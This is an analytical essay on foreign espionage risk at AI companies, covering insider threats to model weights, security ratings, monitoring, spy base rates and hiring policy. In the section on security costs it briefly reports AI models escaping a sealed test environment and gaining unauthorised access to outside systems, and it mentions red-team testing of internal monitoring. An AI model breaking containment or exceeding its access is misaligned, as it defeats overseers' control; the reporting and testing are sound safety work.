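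The main objection to monitoring is privacy. Anthropic lets a small minority of employees opt out, for example because they use Claude Code on customers' data and the monitor cannot yet protect that data well enough. The reason is sensible, but it leaves some of the people with access to customers' data with the least supervision. Ahmad Abouammo had similar access at Twitter, where he looked up critics of the Saudi government for a Saudi official.

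Monitoring also casts suspicion on innocent people. If five of a company's 5,000 employees were spies, a system that flagged 90 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of everyone else in a year would flag four or five spies and about 50 innocent people. More than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent. If foreign contacts or travel raise an employee's score, most of the innocent people flagged will be immigrants. City AM notes that OpenAI tightened its security at a time of rising concern about xenophobia in large technology companies. A company can limit the harm by quietly checking the logs after an alert and questioning the employee only if the logs look suspicious.

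### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most thieves who don't work for a state, such as criminal gangs, activist hackers and corporate spies. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines the last group as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The term is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill, so an ordinary researcher with the right permissions counts as sophisticated.

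That leaves out the people best placed to steal the weights. Ding and Abouammo took information their jobs gave them access to, and neither needed hacking skills. Some of Anthropic's controls, especially approval by a second person, would still hinder such an insider, but the company does not claim they are enough.

The exclusion used to be narrower. Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable insiders under a state's control. That month, the same month the standard took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change, but rewriting a security standard just before having to meet it gives outsiders less reason to trust the standard.

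In August 2026 Anthropic repeated that sophisticated insiders and states using novel attacks were outside the scope of its security measures, and said that no leading AI developer could yet stop them. Anthropic cannot know its competitors' defences in detail, and the claim makes its own shortfall look normal. But it has little to gain from telling investors and customers that a foreign state could steal its main product.

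Anthropic expects protecting itself to get harder. It keeps adding computing sites from providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. Its measures against distillation also mean that a rival that can no longer copy a model through customer accounts has more reason to steal the weights.

The August report lists the same ten controls as the February one. In February Anthropic withheld details about one of them, and in August it withheld caveats about six, without saying which. It may have found more weaknesses, or it may only have described them more fully in the secret version. Publishing the caveats would help thieves, but without them outsiders can't tell how well six of the ten controls work.

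Anthropic also has an unreleased model, known as Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which it offers to selected customers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 security was not good enough for it. The usual argument for modest security, that stolen weights soon become outdated, is weaker here because a thief would get a model that nobody outside Anthropic can buy.

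### Rated at or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

In Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considered SL3 itself well below what a company would need to defend itself against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

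Neither company disputed the rating in its published reply. Anthropic said that protection against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Proto Thema.

The rating for Anthropic matches the company's own account, so it is probably about right. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner and consists mainly of Rosen's judgement, the accounts of the two unnamed people and the complaints of former staff. The assessors' identities and how they tested the defences are not public. Because SL3 is the first level designed to protect against insiders, a company just below it may fail to stop a disgruntled employee acting alone, much less one working for a state.

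The ratings cover only weights, not algorithmic insights. That same week, the National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. A foreign state that stole or reproduced them could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Such a discovery is an algorithmic insight, which someone might explain in a conversation or a short document. A company at SL3 for its weights could protect the discovery much better or much worse.

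Earlier outside estimates were similar. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk given that May, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun some SL4 work, and that others were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own impression, and she was describing more companies than the Financial Times did. If both estimates are right, OpenAI and Anthropic gained at most one level in 18 months, and probably less, despite moving hundreds of people to security. Part of the reason is that growing companies have more data centres, contractors and AI agents to protect, so Anthropic may have had to work hard just to stay at the same level.

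### What security costs in speed

Strong isolation would slow AI research. Rosen told the Financial Times that going beyond SL3 would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and limiting what employees can open. This would make models harder to adjust and improve, with real economic costs. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force and so has no reason to exaggerate the difficulties, said that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government clearances take too long, many important staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

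Competition makes companies even less willing to accept delays. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect against the country's greatest adversaries. NDTV reported that some former staff got the same impression from meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

But Anthropic's campaign in the spring suggests that a company can make large improvements in a few months, and that the main sacrifice is new product features. The work also helped protect Anthropic from its own models, because blocking outgoing traffic and sealing off test systems makes it harder both for a thief to get data out and for a model to escape. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a sealed test environment, and Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests.

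The harm to research is a good argument against adopting SL5 today, but a poor excuse for remaining below SL3, which would hinder research much less. Most of what SL3 requires, such as searching for unauthorised devices and keeping weights behind software that makes copying hard, affects relatively few people, though researchers who need to work directly with the weights would lose some freedom.

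Beyond SL3, the speed argument is about competitors. A company that isolates its research alone may fall behind one that does not, and if the less careful company then loses its model to a state, the careful one has gained little. In the 2026 revision of its policy, Anthropic said that some safeguards are difficult for one company to achieve alone. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the standard. That would be much higher than Anthropic's own standard, so the recommendation places no burden on Anthropic unless governments or competitors act on it.

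### What secrecy costs in openness

Tight control of information can also discourage employees from speaking up. In the weeks before prosecutors announced Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for "accessing and handling sensitive company information". They denied mishandling anything or leaking to the press, and warned in an open letter that abrupt dismissals were making the company's culture less open. OpenAI denied in a memo that it had fired them for raising safety concerns. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for the companies that make them. Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026) notes that no reporting has linked the dismissals to the recorder.

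Outsiders cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what the information was. A company must be able to fire people who mishandle secrets, or it cannot enforce its rules. But employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will say less to outside evaluators, and perhaps to their own security team. This could make spying easier, because companies learn about some security problems from tips. Outsiders told Google about Ding's start-up and Anthropic about the contractors with the stolen key, and employees are the people most likely to notice a colleague behaving oddly.

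Outsiders can review an AI company's work without publishing its secrets, but so far such review has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. It covered misbehaving models, not foreign spies, and there seems to be no comparable public review of how Anthropic protects its model weights.

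A METR employee learned more from a deeper test, spending three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and finding several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed, according to ai.rud.is. The same approach would suit weight security. A few trusted outsiders could read the six withheld caveats, try to get past the controls and publish an overall verdict without the details. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to check their safeguards, Proto Thema reports. Each evaluator would be one more person a foreign service could recruit, so the companies would have to screen them more carefully than Anthropic's suppliers screened their contractors.

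## How likely is it that foreign spies already work in AI companies?

In early October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that China already had spies in both. When the host, Patrick Bet-David, asked how sure he was, Coxon said 90 per cent. He offered no evidence, according to 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a Taiwanese account of South China Morning Post reporting. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, replied on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible.

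Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so he knew what a thief could take. But a researcher in that job would not normally see the security team's investigations. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026), he said that staff talked about spies among themselves, sometimes as a joke. He named nobody, said he did not want a witch hunt and acknowledged that he was not an expert on security procedures. His 90 per cent estimate seems to rest on office talk and on his view that AI companies barely check the people they hire.

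The claim also supports Coxon's case for slowing the AI race. He left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself. He argues that an American lead is worth little because China can steal the results at any time. He may be right, but anyone who wants the race to slow down will find such a claim easy to believe.

Triolo has a point, because a figure from a former employee sounds like inside knowledge. It also casts suspicion on researchers from China, who make up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo cited by Antena 3. But an irresponsible claim could still be true, so we need to work out what would justify a number like Coxon's.

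### Where a number could come from

If each employee has the same small chance p of being a spy, independently of the others, the chance that a company with N employees has no spies is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that it has at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nobody knows the real rate to within a factor of ten. For a company with 5,000 employees, the chance of at least one spy is 39 per cent if one person in 10,000 is a spy, and 99 per cent if one in 1,000 is.

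A few historical rates can serve as comparisons, though none is very good. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. If about 5,000 people worked there, that is one in 1,250. Twitter had about 4,000 employees in 2015, and two of them worked for Saudi Arabia that year, if the charges against Ali Alzabarah are true. That is one in 2,000. About four million Americans hold security clearances. If courts convicted 20 of them of spying every year, which is probably more than they do, the rate would be one in 200,000 a year.

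| One spy per | Where the rate comes from | At least one among 5,000 staff | At least one in each of two such companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 people | Generous guess at yearly convictions of cleared Americans | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 people | Assumption | 39% | 15% |
| 2,000 people | Twitter in 2015, counting one unproven case | 92% | 84% |
| 1,250 people | Wartime Los Alamos | 98% | 96% |
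| 1,000 people | Assumption | 99% | 99% |

Los Alamos and Twitter are in the table only because investigators found spies there, so they make the rate look higher than it is at a typical organisation. Conviction counts make it look too low, because they leave out spies investigators missed. AI companies are probably more like Los Alamos as targets, though their staff are unlikely to share the communist beliefs that led several of the atomic spies to spy for the Soviet Union.

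Coxon's claim was about both companies, which is much stronger than saying that China has a spy in one of them. If each had 5,000 employees, about one employee in 1,700 would have to be a spy for him to be 90 per cent sure that both companies had one. At one in 10,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one company has a spy, but only a 15 per cent chance that both do.

Using an average rate also overstates the certainty. Someone might think it equally likely that states have made a serious effort, resulting in one spy per 1,000 employees, and that they have not, resulting in one per 100,000. The average is about one in 2,000, for which the formula gives 92 per cent. But the formula gives 99 per cent for the higher rate and 5 per cent for the lower, so this person's estimate should be the average of those, 52 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure, Coxon would have to be confident that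 the rate is high, and he has given no public reason for such confidence.

Employees' chances of being spies are also not independent, because spies often come in families and circles of friends. The defendants in the Google processor case, for example, are two sisters and one sister's husband. For the same average number of spies per company, this clustering makes it more likely that a given company has none.

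An intelligence service that wants a source in a particular company can approach one person after another until somebody agrees, and may then protect that source rather than risk recruiting a second. In that case, the chance that the company has a spy depends less on the size of its staff than on the number of approaches and the share that succeed. Twenty approaches a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would give the service a 64 per cent chance of at least one source after a year and 95 per cent after three. These inputs are guesses too, but a company can at least count the approaches that its staff report.

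### What the published counts measure

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) counted about 2,900 incidents in the 2025 fiscal year in which a foreign party sought sensitive information or technology from facilities cleared for secret work. According to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026), the agency identified these among more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contact from such facilities. The total does not show how many attempts succeeded or how many spies already work at these organisations. It covers AI companies only if they hold the necessary clearances, although AI-enabled software was among the technologies sought.

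The most common method, at 28 per cent, was to approach experts, often by requesting a consultation or peer review or inviting them to a conference. Thirty per cent of first contacts came by email, 15 per cent as academic résumés and 14 per cent through web forms. In several regions the collector was most often a commercial company. Some of the 2,900 may therefore be ordinary job applicants and pushy customers, though a state can use either as cover.

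Trends in these figures are also hard to interpret. A year earlier, DCSA (2026) had reported résumés as the most common method, at 28 per cent, with approaches to experts at 21 per cent. Spies may have changed their tactics, or officials may have sorted similar approaches differently. In January 2026 the agency began a campaign urging contractors to report more contacts, so the next total may well rise even if spies behave as before.

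Officials have given other totals in public remarks. One spoke of 30,000 suspicious contacts a year, of which 4,000 or 5,000 were credible, according to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. The agency's director gave a total of more than 32,000, with 3,000 to 4,000 considered serious, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The totals probably differ because they cover different years and use different standards for what is credible or serious. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, lists more than 800 security violations at cleared contractors in fiscal 2025, but these are cases of broken security rules, and most probably involve no spy.

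The official who spoke of 30,000 contacts also said that the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours, or about 730 a year. Delo's *Kitajska in Rusija obtoženi uporabe »spolnega vojskovanja« v Silicijevi dolini*, a Slovenian account of reporting by The Times, says a House committee counted just over 60 cases of Chinese espionage in the United States in four years. A former counterintelligence source told The Times that the real number was much higher. The counts differ partly because the FBI investigates spying by every country and must close many cases without finding a spy. But the gap is so large that the public probably never hears about most investigations.

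The number of arrests depends on how many investigators work on spying as well as on how many spies there are. The White House says counterintelligence arrests rose 42 per cent in 2025, Key4biz reports. The same administration has disbanded the 2023 strike force against technology theft, which had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. Total arrests can therefore rise while fewer investigators look at technology companies.

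AI companies probably know more than anyone else about spying against them, and they choose what to publish. They have good reason to keep quiet about an insider but may gain from publicising an attack from outside. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, without which outsiders can't check the report. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise Intelligence thought the report mostly packaged trends that specialists had known about for years, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

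Security vendors see inside many organisations, but they also profit when customers worry. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, surveyed nearly 900 people at its own summit for defence contractors and security professionals. Only about 28 per cent called their ability to detect and respond to state hackers mature, according to Help Net Security's *Half the defense base still builds security around compliance* (2026). That is believable, but it measures respondents' confidence, not how many had been hacked. In the same article General Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, warns that "there are likely adversaries in your network, and you probably don't know it". He may well be right, but a company that searches its network and finds no intruders can't tell whether there are none or the search missed them.

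Anecdotes from consultants are even weaker evidence. According to TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware*, James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting also said that two Chinese women had tried to get into a Pamir conference without an invitation and already had all the information about the event. They may have been spies, or people who wanted to attend a conference about investing in China.

### How intelligence analysts would put it

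American intelligence analysts have written rules for judging questions like this one. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It ties seven phrases to ranges of probability:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
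| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Coxon's 90 per cent would be "very likely" on this scale, although he went on to call it almost certain.

Analysts state their confidence separately from the probability. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of their evidence and how well they understand the subject. A tossed coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and confidence in that figure is very high. The chance that a particular AI company employs a spy might also be 50 per cent, but with low confidence, because one good source could move it to 5 or 95. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them. The directive doesn't define high or low confidence, and agencies have used the terms inconsistently.

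Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and judgements. The only information Coxon gave about his former employers was that colleagues talked about spies and that the companies did not check people's backgrounds. He assumed, with good reason, that China would try to place or recruit someone there, and he judged that it had succeeded.

Analysts then have to weigh rival explanations and, where they can, name the signs that would change their minds. They can compare explanations by asking how probable each piece of evidence would be under each one. Coxon attributes China's fast progress in AI to copying and stealing from the United States. Spies in American companies would help to explain that progress, but so would distillation, published research and China's own engineers, so the progress is weak evidence of insiders. An American company's secret training method turning up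 in a Chinese model would be better evidence, though the Chinese laboratory might have invented the method itself or hired someone who remembered it. Messages between an employee and a handler would be hard to explain any other way.

### Why the lack of caught spies is weak evidence

No court has found that a state ran an insider at a leading AI company. This is good evidence that there are none only if the public would probably have heard about such a spy by now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company has a spy, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would have heard by now if it did. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to 44 per cent. If the chance of hearing were 90 per cent, the estimate should fall to 9 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is probably closer to the truth, because so many cases surface late or never reach a court.

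Los Alamos had armed guards, censored mail and army counterintelligence officers, but the public still took about 70 years to learn of all four known spies there. Until 1995 the public knew of only two, Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass. That year the US government released deciphered Soviet cables that identified a young physicist, Theodore Hall. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, then used declassified FBI files to identify the fourth, Oscar Seborer, an army technician with training in electrical engineering.

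The FBI had learned about Seborer by luck. In November 1954 Jack Childs, an FBI informant in the American Communist Party, heard a Canadian communist ask a lawyer how to spell the name. A year later the lawyer wrote a note saying that Seborer had given the Soviets the formula for the atomic bomb, then burned it. By then Seborer was in Moscow, having sailed for Europe in 1951. In 1949 his commanding officer at a Navy laboratory had recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the recommendation. Security officials had worried about his communist associations, but none of them had evidence of spying.

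Insiders' accounts can also lead people to believe in spies who do not exist. In the early 1990s, memoirs by KGB officers described an unidentified Los Alamos spy with the code name Perseus. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet or Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, a real spy who was still alive and had not yet been publicly identified.

The laboratory's security checks exposed neither Hall nor Seborer. The decisive evidence came from Soviet cables and from an informant among the Soviets' American allies. If Chinese intelligence has a source at an AI company, the best evidence is probably also in Chinese intelligence communications. American agencies that had read them would have strong reason to keep that secret.

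### Presence, access and damage

The answer depends partly on who counts as a spy. Some officials who discussed Alice Huang thought that passing any information to China was enough. By that standard, leading AI companies almost certainly employ a spy for some government, because thousands of their staff talk about work with friends, investors and former colleagues, some of whom pass on what they hear.

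At least one leading AI company probably employs a spy, even if the term covers only insiders who have a handler. Confidence in this judgement should be low, because it rests on states' motives, weak screening and the history of other industries rather than on any known case. The probability is lower for any particular company, and lower still for China having a spy in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon's estimate of 90 per cent is too high for the public evidence, though someone with access to classified files might have good grounds for it.

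The chance that a spy is present is higher if contractors are counted. If one person in 10,000 were a spy, there would be a 99 per cent chance of at least one among the roughly 50,000 people who rate answers for Anthropic. But someone who only rates answers cannot open the file that holds a model's weights.

What spies can access therefore matters more than whether they are present, and a company can measure access without catching any spies, by listing who can open what. Suppose 200 of a company's 5,000 employees can reach the model weights. If five spies were spread among the staff at random, the chance that at least one of them could reach the weights would be about 18 per cent. A competent intelligence service would improve those odds by looking for people who have access or are likely to get it when they change teams. Even a spy who can't open anything important can tell a handler which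 colleagues are short of money or unhappy at work, and so may be worth approaching.

The damage usually varies greatly from spy to spy. Even after historians identified Seborer, Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies. The harm also depends on whether the recipients can use the material. East Germany's foreign intelligence service collected huge amounts of scientific and technological information in West Germany, but the East German organisations that received it were not very good at using it. China's AI laboratories would have much less trouble using a stolen training method.

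The most often quoted estimate of the damage, up to $600 billion a year, is not much help. It comes from a private American commission on intellectual property theft, and it covers counterfeit goods and pirated software as well as trade secrets. It is also not limited to China, though TechSpot presents it as the cost to the United States of China's theft of trade secrets.

Nobody has published evidence that an insider working for a foreign government has damaged an AI company. This is somewhat reassuring about the theft of model weights, because a developer would have a fair chance of recognising its own model if a foreign company offered it to the public. It is much less reassuring about algorithmic insights, because a rival could use a stolen training method for years without its models resembling the developer's.

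## What can governments do, and should they restrict hiring?

The United States prosecutes people who steal AI secrets and warns companies about foreign spies, but it leaves most security decisions to the companies. Companies may hire Chinese citizens like anyone else with permission to work. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, the former researcher who is 90 per cent sure that China has spies in both companies, wants compulsory background checks and possibly hiring limits like those in the aerospace and defence industries.

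### Prosecutions

In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep sensitive American technology from hostile states. It brought together the FBI, export-control officials and prosecutors from 14 US Attorneys' Offices, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. By the end of 2024 it had charged people in 25 cases, including Linwei Ding's, though many of the others concerned illegal exports of parts and equipment.

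The Trump administration has disbanded the strike force, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The White House cites the 42 per cent rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how technology cases have fared. Prosecutors can still bring those cases, and in 2026 they charged Alfozan and the three engineers in the Google processor case. But the government has probably lost the routine contact between prosecutors and the export officials who know which technologies matter. The Commerce Department has also lost expertise. In January 2026 the administration pushed out two key officials from an office that deals with Chinese technology, as Sherman (2026) describes in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*.

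On 13 October 2026, the day prosecutors announced Alfozan's arrest, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force, using the administration's term for AI. It will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse advanced AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Blanche also wants it to help keep critical AI technology away from bad actors, but it is unclear how much attention it will give to model theft, which is a different crime from misuse.

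### Warnings and help with security

Governments can warn companies before secrets are stolen, whereas prosecution usually comes afterward. But many official warnings are too general to act on. After Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that companies and the government "need to be wary" of espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). The name of a fake consulting company or a suspicious investor would be more useful to a security team, but agencies often withhold such details to protect their sources.

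In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to offer AI companies more practical help. They had 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The help may include threat intelligence, staged attacks to test defences, assistance with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. Help with vetting is probably the most valuable, because the agencies can check applicants against classified records that private firms cannot see. The deadline passed in early October, and there seems to be no public account of what the partnerships have done.

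The same memorandum directs the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI technology that threatens the United States. Chinese laboratories therefore also have reason to worry about American spies.

Companies also need legal protection to share what they know. The US law on sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The law mainly concerns hacking, so even if renewed, it would do little to help two AI companies share information about a job applicant they both suspect.

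### Legal duties to secure models

California has the most direct American law. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft "by internal or external parties" (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They may black out details for security reasons, but must not make materially false statements about whether they follow their published plan. The law prescribes no particular standards for the plan, as an analysis for the California Legislature points out.

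Developers must report stolen weights to the state within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury. This rule would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and kept it for research. The law may not last, because in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a group to challenge state AI laws, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains. Blanche has since folded that group into his new task force.

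The European Union asks for more through its code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to state which attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and a team of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which almost exactly matches RAND's OC3. The chapter doesn't name states, but the company must also include any "other expected threat actors", and a leading AI developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect states to target it.

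The code also requires companies to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors with access to unreleased weights, limit how many people have that access, periodically test staff integrity, and inspect sensitive sites for unauthorised people and devices. Companies must report a serious breach involving stolen weights to the EU's AI Office within five days. The Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

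Neither California nor the EU requires companies to protect algorithmic insights, so a company could comply with both sets of rules and still let a researcher describe its best training method to an outsider.

In the White House accord of September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls cover what models can do and whether they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the quoted terms concerns theft, spying or staff vetting. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"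 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as telling companies to police themselves. Reuters reports that minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the government and the companies could still add security against spies.

### Should security standards be compulsory?

Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be required to do more, and economic reasoning supports this. When a state steals a model, much of the harm falls on people other than the developer, so without a requirement the developer will spend too little on preventing theft. A common rule would also remove companies' fear of losing ground to less careful competitors.

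Trump argues that regulation would give China the lead, according to Johnson (2026) in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*. An American rule would not bind DeepSeek. But as NDTV's article points out, a country that speeds up without protecting its research also gives its rival more to steal.

Requiring SL5 would slow AI companies down, which is a reason not to require it yet. But a legal minimum of SL3, checked by an outside inspector, seems worth the delay even for someone who cares mainly about beating China. The minimum would need regular updates because AI is making attackers stronger, and legislatures tend to act slowly.

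### Pressure on citizens and relatives

The best argument for restricting hiring is that the Chinese state can pressure Chinese citizens in ways it can't pressure most of their colleagues. China's National Intelligence Law obliges them to support intelligence work, and they may have family in China whom the police can reach. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a former official living in New Jersey to return to China. Its organizers had flown his elderly father over from China to pressure him.

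That campaign was meant to bring a man back, not to get secrets. There seems to be no public case of China using relatives to extract information from an AI company's employee, though victims would have good reason to keep quiet.

Foreign governments can put pressure on employees through family or property abroad, but citizenship is a poor guide to who is exposed. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai is easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. A rule aimed at this risk would be based on relatives and property abroad, and it would cover ties to Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia as well as China.

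### What the convictions support

Many defendants in American espionage and technology-theft cases have ties to China, but Chinese intelligence also recruits people without such ties if they have access and need money. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with heavy debts, got 20 years in 2019 for selling secrets to a Chinese agent who had found him on LinkedIn. Korbein Schultz, an army intelligence analyst, got seven years in 2025 for selling documents to someone he had met online.

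No one from China has a standing espionage conviction for stealing an AI company's secrets, because a judge threw out Ding's. The other technology cases in the public record involve countries other than China. Abouammo worked for Saudi Arabia, Alfozan is Saudi, and the three engineers accused in the Google processor case are Iranian. Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, three were born in the United States, and the fourth, Klaus Fuchs, was a German-born physicist who came with the British team.

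These are small numbers from a biased sample, but they suggest that a rule aimed at one nationality would leave most of the known routes open.

### What defence contractors do

Coxon's comparison with defence contractors is weaker than it seems. US arms-export rules generally require companies to get a licence before sharing technical data on weapons with foreigners. But permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum count as "US persons", and companies may treat them like citizens. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, so the rules would not have kept him out.

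Companies that go further can face legal action. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs, though it dropped the case in 2025. An AI company that turned away permanent residents because they came from China would risk a similar claim, so a broad hiring restriction would need a new law.

Security clearances are stricter, since they normally go only to citizens after a government investigation. Michael Schena and Jinchao Wei both had one.

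### Who would be left out

By MacroPolo's count, researchers from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI talent in the United States in 2022, based on papers accepted that year for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MacroPolo defines origin by where a researcher took a first degree, so the 38 per cent includes people who have since become American. A ban on Chinese citizens would therefore exclude fewer people than that figure suggests. However, the share had risen from 27 per cent in 2019 and may have changed again since 2022.

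Even a much smaller share would be a serious loss, and some of the people shut out would go to Chinese laboratories. Qian Xuesen, for example, who helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. After five years of restrictions he left for China, where he led the missile programme.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that some researchers will return to China anyway, and that it is better if they leave before learning the newest methods. This is a fair reason to limit what new staff can see, but a bad reason to dismiss people who already know the methods, because a dismissed researcher could immediately take to Beijing knowledge that a spy would need years to collect.

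### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried a programme aimed at one country. The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but it increasingly prosecuted academics for failing to declare Chinese funding or posts. At the end of 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because some were abroad or still awaiting trial. But several academic cases collapsed, including those against Anming Hu and the MIT engineer Gang Chen.

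The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its National Security Division, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that grouping cases under China's name had created a harmful impression. The Justice Department's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* records that he later co-led the strike force. It focused on sensitive technologies, whichever hostile state wanted them, which was a better way to choose cases.

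Researchers at Stanford estimated in 2024 that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left moved to China. China was offering better pay and laboratories in those years too, so the initiative can't explain the whole increase. It probably also made researchers who had seen colleagues lose their careers over paperwork more hesitant to tell the FBI about strange requests from home.

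### Screening 5,000 people for one spy

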